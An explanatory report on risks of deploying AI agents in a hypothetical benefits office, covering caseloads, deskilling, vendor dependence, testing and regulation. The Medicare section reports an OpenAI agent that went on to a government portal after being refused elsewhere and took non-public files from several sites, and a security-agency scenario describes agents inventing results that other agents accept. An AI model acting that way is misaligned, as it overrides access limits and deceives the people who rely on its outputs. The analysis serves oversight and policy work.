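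### People whom paperwork deterred

Some of the new demand comes from people who were always entitled to claim. Schmitz and colleagues note that obstacles to applying mostly deter poorer and less digitally literate people, and that an app for requesting municipal services in Boston raised the number of reports by 33%. A judge in Washington state told Law360 that filings written with AI were "both a blessing and a curse", because they help people without lawyers pursue claims but have greatly increased her workload.

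It is unclear how many people now receive money they would otherwise have missed. In the German social courts, claimants contest refusals more often, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. Even so, if the success rate stays the same while the caseload rises by 55%, 55% more people win.

Those successes can still push spending over budget. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a government could face a shortfall even if every new claim were valid and cost nothing to process. Some claimants also misuse AI to make dishonest claims. The Brazilian cases include attempts to obtain disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates.

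Claimants' agents can add to the housing office's workload while helping more tenants challenge wrong refusals. Suppose the office refuses 1,500 of its 10,000 daily claims, 150 of them wrongly, and 5% of refused tenants appeal whether or not the refusal was correct. At two hours per appeal, the resulting 75 appeals a day occupy about 21 officials. If agents raise the share who appeal to 20%, and longer letters raise the time per appeal to three hours, the office receives 300 appeals a day and needs about 129 officials. But tenants now challenge 30 wrong refusals a day instead of seven or eight. The woman who shares a flat with her brother might be among them, because her agent could read the notice and ask where the household income of 4,300 came from.

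These appeals are useful to the office as well. They arrive from outside the system, so they can expose errors that the flags miss.

### Fees, limits and more agents

Governments responded in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They made it harder to submit in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced AI tools of their own in 21. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation.

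Such obstacles are quick to introduce, but they again deter the people AI had just helped. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many countries. Authorities also cannot ignore requests just because a chatbot wrote them. According to Media Drum World, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats an AI-drafted request like any other.

TechRadar's *"Everyone's got a free lawyer"* mentions word limits and templates as possible responses to long complaints. In the housing office, a word limit would remove some padding, but a template without a free-text box would leave the woman nowhere to mention her brother.

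Another approach is to use one person's case to help others. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, cites the organisation's website for information requests, WhatDoTheyKnow, which adds every request to a public collection. If the housing office published how it treats brothers and sisters who share a flat, later tenants in the same position might not need to appeal. Other ideas on mySociety's list suit benefits less well. For example, the British Academy awards grants by drawing lots among applications that score above a threshold. That can be fair when the number of grants is limited, but every tenant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to housing benefit.

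An office that answers claimants' agents with its own agents may create further demand. Suppose the evidence agent asks for a payslip, and the tenant's agent sends it within seconds along with two questions. The office must answer both, and each answer may prompt another message. If every message leads to r further messages on average, one message produces 1/(1 − r) messages in total, including itself. That is two messages at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. At r = 1 the exchange has no natural end. People normally stop writing when they get tired or busy, but software doesn't have these limits. The office could cap the number of exchanges on each claim and have an official telephone the tenant once the cap is reached.

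Companies that sell agents to claimants could also learn what the office's agents respond to. A firm that files thousands of late claims might discover that "I was in hospital" succeeds more often than "they kept me in for a few days", and use the first phrase for every client who had been in hospital. Each letter would be true, but officials would learn less about each tenant's circumstances from letters that all sound alike.

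### An outside agent in a Medicare portal

Claimants' agents act for somebody who has business with the office, but in June 2026 an agent with no such business obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models.

The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after a senator's request. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers normally use for aggregated figures.

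| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent retrieves public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
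| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, rates the impact as low and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from the government |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

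OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

The delay was more serious. OpenAI first notified the Australian government twelve weeks after the incident, and at least four weeks after learning of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia's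 security team similarly concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem, so the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

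The number of affected sites grew. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites seemed entirely normal. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Kwon said the company now monitored training runs in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to a further incident within 48 hours.

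The government now plans a dedicated regulator that can penalise companies for not reporting incidents rapidly. The recommendations it accepted include considering criminal law reforms. One suggested offence would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that the full review remains unpublished, which Albanese attributed to national security. Legislation is due in 2027.

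This was a test of one company's agent, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way on government websites, but it does show that an office needs more than rules for its own agents. Even if the housing office restricted its five agents perfectly, a stranger's agent could still work through its public rent calculator overnight. The office would need logs that let staff detect such access without a tip from the agent's operator, and someone to read the security inbox every day.

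### Skills that officials lose

Change among officials is slower and harder to see. Those who no longer assess ordinary claims get out of practice, and new recruits never get any. The evidence for this comes mainly from other kinds of work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

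Deciding a benefit claim is closer to accounting than to detecting a polyp, which is a visual skill. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff relied for years on software that automated part of the accounts. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants struggled to do the task themselves. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that both workers and managers can fail to notice such a loss while the software is running. This is a single case, but a benefits office would have the same difficulty, because decisions would still go out on time while staff lost the skill to make them.

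Officials also lose their knowledge of particular cases. An official who has dealt with the same landlords for ten years knows which of them raise the rent just before a tenant claims. She may never have written this down, and the agents' logs do not contain it. Officials who review flagged claims still learn from them, but they see many suspicious payslips and few ordinary ones, which makes it harder to judge what is suspicious.

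After a few years the office may be unable to go back to deciding claims without agents. If an official needs an hour for each claim and works seven hours a day, 10,000 daily claims require about 1,430 officials. Suppose the office has kept 100. If it switches the agents off, those 100 can decide 700 claims a day, and after ten working days 93,000 tenants are waiting. Hiring would not help quickly if training takes six months and most of the people who could provide it have left.

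The accountable owner's power to suspend the agents is then much less useful. She can stop the wrong refusals only by also stopping most of the correct payments, so she may leave a faulty system running. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this dependency and argue that governments may find it hard to reverse the delegation even when an AI system performs poorly. Their institutional argument is theoretical, but the housing office's figures support it.

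The office could keep some capacity by having officials decide a random 2% of claims from the original documents. About 29 officials would be needed to decide these 200 claims a day. The office could also use their decisions to check the agents' continuously. In an emergency, these officials could handle urgent cases, such as tenants facing eviction, while a simple program continued to pay existing tenants last month's amount. New applicants would still have to wait. The arrangement removes some of the savings that justified the agents, so a finance ministry is likely to cut it first.

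### Dependence on a supplier

An office that cannot go back to manual work depends heavily on the company behind its language model. Rystrøm and colleagues list dependence on vendors among the questions researchers ask about a government's capacity to run AI. The housing office is especially exposed because all five agents and the orchestrator use the same model.

The supplier may retire that model altogether. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppose the housing office gets 60 days' notice. It needs ten working days to run last year's claims through the replacement, 30 to investigate the differences and adjust the prompts, and 20 to approve the result. This takes 60 working days, or twelve weeks, but the old model is available for less than nine. The office must shorten the tests or stop its agents for more than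 three weeks.

Disputes can cut the time further. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order.

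The dispute was about military use and surveillance, but the order also applied to civilian agencies that used the same models for office work. These agencies have to replace a model that may be working well. The housing office could complete its 60 working days of testing if it had six months' notice, but an immediate ban would leave its 100 officials to handle a growing backlog without the model.

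Keeping a second supplier in reserve reduces this risk, provided the office regularly tests the reserve model on the office's own prompts. The 200 claims that officials decide by hand each day would make a good test set. The office could also use a model with open weights, which it can download and run on its own computers. No supplier can withdraw a copy the office already holds. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such models can also let public bodies process sensitive data that they could not give to a proprietary model. However, the office would need the hardware and specialists to run the model itself.

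### Officials who can refuse

In the American dispute, a company rather than an official limited what the government could do with its agents. Traditionally, the people who carry out orders have partly filled that role. If a housing minister wanted to delay payments in districts that voted for the opposition, an administrator could make the agents do it by changing a line in the orchestrator's instructions. If 1,430 officials did the work instead, many of them would see the instruction, and any of them could refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

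*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that states have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that this need gives people influence because they can withhold their co-operation. If AI does the work instead, rulers need less co-operation and have less reason to respect the people who used to provide it. On this argument, many separate decisions to replace human work would be enough, even without hostile AI or a coup, and each decision may be reasonable.

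If each of the 1,430 officials has a 0.1% chance of exposing the minister's order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is roughly 76%. If only five people can see the orchestrator's instructions, that chance falls to about 0.5%. Assuming independence overstates the large office's advantage, because officials watch their colleagues and answer to the same superiors, so they tend to stay silent together.

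Officials have a mixed record of resisting improper instructions. In 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax authority, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list away with the treasury secretary's support. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, however, officials sent out debt notices for years despite early warnings from lawyers. Most of them were following a procedure that their superiors described as legal, which is probably more common than receiving a clear order to break the law.

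Officials can also refuse what the law requires. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. So the ability to refuse protects citizens only as far as officials judge the law correctly and are willing to act on that judgment. Even if officials rarely refuse an unlawful order, a minister who cannot be sure they will obey has a reason to avoid giving one.

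O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, suggest designing agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they serve tell them to. They consider this particularly important for agents that exercise government power. Such an agent would have no pension to lose by refusing, and it could apply the same standard to every order, however many it received.

The proposal faces several difficulties in a multi-agent office. The law may be unclear. An agent that followed the highest Dutch administrative court would have enforced the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits until 2019. An orchestrator could also divide an unlawful order into harmless parts. It might send the evidence agent a list of postcodes for extra checks and tell the payment agent to wait for those checks. Neither agent would see that the postcodes matched the election results. Agents that share a model will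 also tend to refuse or comply together, so the minister's staff could reword the order until all of them accept it, or buy a different model.

Refusals can also harm claimants. If the agents mistakenly refused to process 0.5% of lawful claims, 50 tenants a day would wait for their money. It is therefore safer for an agent that detects a possible breach to pause the action and pass it to a person outside the minister's chain of command. The office could also automatically send every change to the orchestrator's instructions to an independent auditor. An improper order to an agent would be harder for a minister to deny than one given to an official over the telephone, because it has to exist as text.

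### Why people feel they lose control

The public may react to agents in government even where nobody abuses them. Wuttke and colleagues tested this in a pre-registered survey experiment, recruiting 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analysing 1,198 of them. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. The researchers randomly varied whether each description showed people doing the work or AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph about one problem: that government would become dependent on AI, that nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning was opaque.

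After each description, participants answered questions about their trust in government and their sense of control, such as how far they agreed that "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected their lives. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

| Description | Feeling of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits only | about 4.50 |
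| AI, with benefits and dependency | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and decisions that are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and opaque reasoning | 5.43 |

The description that mentioned only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel they had less control. When the description included a problem, trust fell below the level for human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less AI in government. The three problems had similar effects.

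The size of some effects should be treated with caution, because participants had just read a paragraph about a specific danger and some change in their answers was to be expected. The experiment measured reactions to hypothetical descriptions within minutes, and people who receive their housing benefit on time might give the matter little thought. The paper also gives the same figure, 45.4%, for participants who wanted more AI and for those who felt a lack of control after reading about human officials, so one may be a mistake.

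The results are more informative about the description that stated no problem with AI. It presented AI as efficient and limited to routine tasks, much as governments do, yet respondents still felt less in control in all three fields. A ministry that responds to public unease only by advertising faster decisions may therefore gain trust without relieving that unease. Wuttke and colleagues did not test whether a remedy such as the right to have an official decide the claim would help. An office that kept some officials practised at deciding claims could offer that right to a small number of randomly chosen tenants and ask them the same questions.

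## Whether to deploy before the risks are known

The imaginary housing-benefit office could avoid most of these problems by leaving its agents switched off. Tenants would then depend on officials, who are slower and also make mistakes. Supporters of early use want governments to start now and learn from experience, while more cautious people want better tests and safeguards first. Both groups accept that nobody can list every failure in advance.

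### The case for going ahead

Supporters of early deployment argue that slow decisions already harm people. A tenant who waits two months for a correct decision can fall behind on her rent, just as she can if the office wrongly refuses her. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini report in their 2026 framework that reviews of large infrastructure projects in Germany sometimes take longer than the projects themselves. Staff shortages will probably add to such delays. The German Federal Employment Agency expects to lose about 35% of its workforce by 2032.

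Unlike officials, agents can work through the night, and their software can save every step. Officials rarely record, for example, why they decided not to telephone a claimant's doctor. Supporters of early deployment also argue that planning has limits. According to the World Economic Forum, even a rigorous assessment misses obstacles such as procurement rules, old software and staff concerns, which often become visible only once implementation begins. It adds that governments that delay may come to depend on products designed without regard to local needs. Its goal is an "agentic state", in which agents coordinate work across institutions. The phrase is also the title of a 2025 paper by Ilves and colleagues.

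But these supporters do not recommend starting with benefit decisions. For the framework, experts rated 70 government functions from one to four on their potential for agents and on how complex it would be to use agents responsibly. A function's readiness score is its potential rating minus its complexity rating. The table shows the functions closest to the work of the housing office.

| Function | Readiness score | Rank out of 70 | Readiness |
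|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation and processing | 1.67 | 7 | High |
| Case tracking and orchestration | 1.50 | 11 | Medium |
| Benefit calculation and distribution | 1.50 | 12 | Medium |
| Payment processing and reconciliation | 1.33 | 14 | Medium |
| Application intake and initial processing | 1.00 | 34 | Medium |
| Eligibility assessment and verification | Below 1.00 | 61 | Low |

The claim that half of government functions are ready for agents combines the high and medium groups. Under the framework, only the ten functions in the high group are suitable for early use, and those in the medium group should be phased in after further preparation. An office that followed this ranking might let an agent sort leases and payslips but would not let one decide who is eligible.

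The scores are expert estimates of typical conditions, and nobody measured how well agents perform these functions. The severity of mistakes makes up only one sixth of the complexity score, and raising its rating from the lowest value to the highest lowers readiness by just 0.5. Well-organised data and easy integration can therefore outweigh the possibility of serious harm.

### What pilots have measured

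The framework describes four government projects, with figures from the organisations that run them. Ukraine's Diia.AI, an assistant that can carry out some services as well as explain them, had more than 290,000 users after its launch in September 2025 and issued over 7,000 income certificates. An assistant for federal employees in the United Arab Emirates reportedly resolves more than 80% of questions about personnel law and policy by itself. The German Federal Employment Agency estimates that an agent that turns requests for software changes into structured tickets could save one team 150 hours a month, assuming 20 tickets a day at 20 minutes each. The fourth project drafts decisions on German construction permits under human oversight, and the World Economic Forum gives no results for it.

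These projects are evidence that agents can do useful work for governments. But the published figures do not include error rates, and a confident wrong answer to an employee may be counted as a resolved question. The tasks are also much easier to check than a benefit claim. An income certificate reproduces data that the state already holds, while a benefit claim can depend on a judgement about whether two people are a couple. The Borken trial, which did measure accuracy, reached only 60% on a task close to a benefit decision.

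Interest in agents has outpaced such evidence. In a Capgemini survey of 350 public-sector organisations, 90% planned to explore or deploy agents within two to three years. The research firm Gartner expects companies and other organisations to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls, a forecast the World Economic Forum cites as a caution. Neither these plans nor Gartner's guess about future cancellations shows whether claimants would be better off.

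A convincing pilot would give the same claims to agents and to officials, then compare how long each took and how often each was wrong. None of the four descriptions contains such a comparison.

### The case for waiting

An automated mistake can affect far more people than one official's mistake. An official who wrongly treats brothers and sisters as couples decides about seven claims a day, but agents with the same misunderstanding would apply it to all 10,000 claims. If 200 of those claims come from siblings who share a flat, and one official in ten makes the mistake, officials would misjudge about 20 of them, while the agents would misjudge all 200.

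A supporter can reply that the office could correct the agents with one new instruction, whereas retraining more than a thousand officials would take months. This helps once somebody notices the mistake, but noticing it may take longer with agents, because they give every tenant in this position the same wrong answer. When officials disagree, a refused tenant may hear that a neighbour in the same situation receives the benefit, and ask why.

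Tenants also cannot take their claims to another housing office if the agents keep making mistakes, so the office lacks the incentive a bank has to fix errors for fear of losing customers. The office could limit its pilot to volunteers and let everyone else use the old procedure, which would at least avoid experimenting on people without their consent. But volunteers may be more comfortable with computers and have simpler claims, so good results for them might not carry over to other tenants.

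Some harms also outlast the mistake, since paying arrears after an appeal does not give a tenant back her flat.

The security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom come closest to this position in official guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives their advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The office's plan conflicts with this advice because housing claims contain bank details and information about family circumstances.

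The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary. If the office requires a new copy of an unchanged lease every year, dropping that requirement may save as much work as an agent that reads the copies, without adding a system that could fail.

Delaying deployment helps only if somebody uses the time to test how agents behave in a benefits office and publishes the results.

### Compared with which officials?

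Much of the disagreement depends on how well officials do the job now. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit each day, and 8,650 of them are entitled to it. Officials take 30 days to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 100 of each day's applicants. The agents decide immediately but wrongly refuse 150. Each wrong refusal takes another 180 days to overturn.

Entitled tenants wait a total of 277,500 days for their money when officials handle the claims, and 27,000 days when agents do. The agents cut waiting by 90% even though they make 50% more wrong refusals. The total wait would still be shorter with agents if officials needed only two days per claim.

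In this calculation, one extra day for 180 people equals 180 extra days for one person. Most tenants can manage a day's delay, but someone who waits half a year may lose her home. If the office counted only tenants who wait more than two months, the officials would harm 100 people a day and the agents 150, so the same facts would favour the officials. No pilot can settle how much a small gain for many people should count against a serious loss for a few.

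The example also assumes that every wrongly refused tenant eventually wins on appeal. If most never appeal, both totals greatly understate the harm from wrong refusals.

Few offices know their own error rate. The housing office could measure its own by having two experienced officials independently decide 500 old claims again from the original documents, without seeing the first result. Officials might turn out to make more errors than assumed, which would strengthen the case for agents. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, withdrew many fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved.

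The office also has to choose a fair comparison. Agents may do better than an understaffed team but worse than the same team would if it spent the agents' budget on more staff. Simpler software is another alternative, which the World Economic Forum itself says is sometimes more appropriate.

### Which decisions can be undone?

The other main disagreement is over reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, tells organisations to consider whether an agent's actions are easy to reverse. A change to an internal meeting time is easy to reverse, but a sale may not be, because it creates obligations to other people.

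The framework includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. By the company's account, the agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Reviewers audit a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

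A benefit refusal is harder to place on this scale. Changing "refused" to "granted" in the database takes seconds, and the tenant may lose nothing if the office does it before her rent is due. But if the correction takes three months, she may have moved out by then. The office should therefore judge reversibility by what happens to the tenant, and set a deadline for finding mistakes based on when she needs the money.

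The office could also let agents grant claims but leave every refusal to an official. This protects entitled tenants from wrong refusals by an agent, although an agent could still award them too little. Tenants who receive too much may later have to repay it. To protect them, the office would have to write off overpayments to those who gave truthful information. If agents wrongly granted 100 claims a day, each worth 300 a month, and the office took three months to notice each error, it would lose 90,000 on each day's claims. A finance ministry might reject that cost, but it would at least know how much the protection costs.

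### Benchmarks that do not match the work

Before running its own tests, an office might look at benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers to see whether any benchmark was informative enough for public-sector use.

Six criteria for testing AI systems were derived from research on public administration and automation. The tasks should be realistic, belong to the public sector or meet its requirements, and form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The results should report overall performance, cost, and fairness between groups of people.

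With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 518 of the papers as agent benchmarks. Of these, 308 used realistic tasks, 94 of those also tested a process, and eight of the 94 also concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported all the required measures. The researchers list the subjects of these eight as court decisions, climate finance, logistics and security.

The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on a sample of papers. On whether a benchmark tested a process, agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The model accepted 27.3% of papers on this criterion, while the researchers accepted 8.8%. They argue that accepting more papers makes their negative result safer. That is true for this criterion, but the model accepted fewer papers than they did as public-sector work (15.2% against 23.5%), so it may have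 missed some relevant ones.

The main conclusion is still fairly secure, because only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness. Any complete benchmark would have to come from that paper or from one where the model missed some of the measures.

Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness, which is a serious gap for a benefits office. If a tenth of claims come from tenants writing in a second language, an agent could decide only 60% of those claims correctly and about 93% of the rest, and still be right on 90% overall.

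Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat each missing criterion as a limit on what they can conclude from a score. Even a benchmark that met all six criteria would not include an office's own forms, registers and instructions, so the office has to test the system on those itself.

### Looking for failures that no single agent causes

The Gradient Institute recommends testing agents in stages, from simulations to sandboxes (closed copies of a system in which mistakes affect nobody), because agents that work correctly alone can still fail together, according to Scoop's *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents*. IMDA says that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as more unpredictable agents interact.

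The housing office could send claims through a copy of its whole system, from the application form to the final letter, and compare the results with answers experts had worked out beforehand. A random sample of claims can miss rare cases. If siblings who share a flat make up one claim in 500, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. A sample of 1,500 reduces that chance to 5%. Asking officials and tenants' advisers to write claims based on the unusual cases they remember would cost less than enlarging the sample.

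Testers can also cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection or chaos testing. They might switch off the tax register, delay its replies or make it return two different salaries for one person. Testing single faults is manageable, but 20 possible faults can combine into 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The office could begin with faults that have already occurred and with pairs that affect the same piece of information.

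Some refusals happen even though no part of the system has failed. The night porter lost his benefit because the office waited only five days for his employer's answer, which came on the sixth. For such cases, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with an outcome they want to prevent, such as refusing an entitled tenant, and ask when each action could lead to it. For example, moving a claim on after five days is unsafe if the employer hasn't replied and the missing answer will count against the tenant. Analysts could discover this before anyone builds the system.

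The office could next run the agents on current claims while officials continue to make the real decisions. Neither group should see the other's results. Experts would then examine a sample of the disagreements, because a disagreement alone does not show which decision is right. They should also check some claims on which both agree, since officials and agents may make the same mistake. The evidence agent normally writes to employers and claimants, so the office would have to either block those messages and leave part of the process untested, or send them and let the trial affect real people.

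When the agents start making decisions that count, the office can begin with 100 claims a day and expand slowly. Ukraine offered Diia.AI on a web portal before extending it to an app with more than 24 million users. A small start limits the damage but delays the discovery of faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, the office needs 30 working days at 100 claims a day to have a 95% chance of encountering it. If staff notice only one in ten such errors, they need 300 working days to have a 95% chance of spotting one.

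Other faults appear only under a full workload. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which other agents accept as true. A trial with 100 claims a day might never trigger this failure, so the office should also run 10,000 fictitious claims a day through its sandbox.

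Offices can learn about rare faults faster if they share incident reports. A fault that affects one claim in 100,000 would appear about once in four years at an office with 100 claims a working day. Fifty such offices together would see it about once a month. Reports would have to describe the combination of agents and data that caused the failure, because another office would not know what to look for if the report said only "incorrect refusal". Officials also need protection from automatic blame, or they will be reluctant to report anything.

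The table applies these methods to three failures in the housing office.

| Method | Siblings treated as a couple | Missing salary when the tax register is offline | Advice groups tell tenants to omit old leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole system | Finds it if the test includes siblings | Misses it if the register stays online | Misses it |
| Injecting faults | Misses it, since nothing is broken | Finds it if testers switch off the register | Misses it |
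| Running beside officials | Finds it if officials judge siblings correctly | Finds it only if the register fails during the trial | Misses it, since tenants do not see the agents' decisions |
| Expanding in stages | Finds it if a tenant complains or an official checks | Finds it only if the register fails and someone checks the payments | May find it once advisers learn how the agents respond |
| Sharing incident reports | Finds it if another office has noticed it | Finds it if another office has noticed it | Finds it if another office has noticed it |

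People change their behaviour only once they know how the system works, so the housing office needs to keep checking for problems after the system reaches full volume. The World Economic Forum also wants governments to set points at which they decide whether to expand, change or end a pilot, so that it does not become permanent without a decision. Before the trial, the office should write down which results would lead it to end the trial.

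The office also needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the system that is known to work, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. Restoring the software does not correct letters already sent, so the office must also be able to find and reopen every claim that the faulty version decided.

### What official guidance says about interaction

The five countries' security guidance covers risks from interaction between agents, including errors that spread through a system, agents trusting each other too much, and the difficulty of finding a cause afterwards. It recommends setting strict boundaries at each handoff and having designers or operators, rather than the agents, decide when a person must approve an action.

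The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for decisions with moderate stakes. This may add little protection if the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to share their mistakes. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions but advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. These passages are hard to reconcile, and an office could cite either one to support its plans.

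Singapore's framework devotes a section to risks from several agents, including misunderstandings between them, conflicting goals, unplanned collusion, and "agent sprawl", in which an organisation loses track of its agents. In its example of conflicting goals, one agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA says researchers are still studying whether such systems create entirely new kinds of risk. It recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, but leaves the decision to proceed to the organisation. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

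Reid and colleagues go into more detail and identify risks that no existing body can act on, but they deliberately make no policy recommendations. The National AI Centre says in *When AI agents interact* that further Australian guidance on agents is coming.

Binding rules are more general. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Such systems will need risk management, logging and human oversight once the duties for them take effect. The Act has no separate chapter on agents, but it requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. This could cover the housing office's agents, although "where relevant" leaves much room for interpretation.

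An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office instructs US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum does not directly govern a city's housing office, and it contains no specific rules on how AI agents interact.

| Document | Is it binding? | Does it address interaction between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries' security guidance | No | Yes, mainly as a security risk |
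| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, in a section on multi-agent risks |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties phased in | Briefly, in the duty to monitor systems after sale |
| US memorandum of April 2025 | On federal agencies | Not specifically |

An office can meet its legal duties without following the most relevant advice. It could partly fix this by writing the advice into its contracts. A contract could, for example, require the supplier to test all the agents together, which the guidance only recommends.

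### Three levels of authority

In the FedScoop opinion article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who advises organisations on adopting AI, proposes that US agencies match their safeguards to what a system is allowed to do. The proposal has no official force, but it offers a practical compromise between deploying and waiting.

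At the lowest level, AI reads approved information and makes suggestions, and a person remains responsible for acting. Tsipursky would let agencies use such systems widely with ordinary safeguards. At the middle level, agents take reversible actions within narrow limits, with short-lived access rights and complete logs. At the highest level, agents can change important records, communicate externally without review, or make decisions with legal or financial consequences. Before allowing this, an agency would need independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, and a tested plan for handling incidents and quickly withdrawing access.

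Every system would come with an authority statement listing the data and networks it can reach, how it can communicate, and what it can do without human approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in that authority, which would make gradual expansion harder to overlook. If the evidence agent started by reading one register and later gained access to four, an official would have to sign for the change.

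The proposal does not discuss interaction between agents, and applying it to each agent separately would wrongly give the lightest safeguards to the eligibility agent, which makes the most consequential judgement. That agent only produces an amount or a refusal, so it looks like a low-level adviser. The payment and letter agents would be placed at the highest level because their actions have financial and legal consequences. But they only carry out the eligibility agent's result, and no official checks that result first when a claim is unflagged.

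The housing office should therefore write one authority statement for the whole chain of agents and classify the chain by the most serious action that can follow without a person's decision. The classification would be lower if the agents only prepared the file and an official decided the claim from the original documents.
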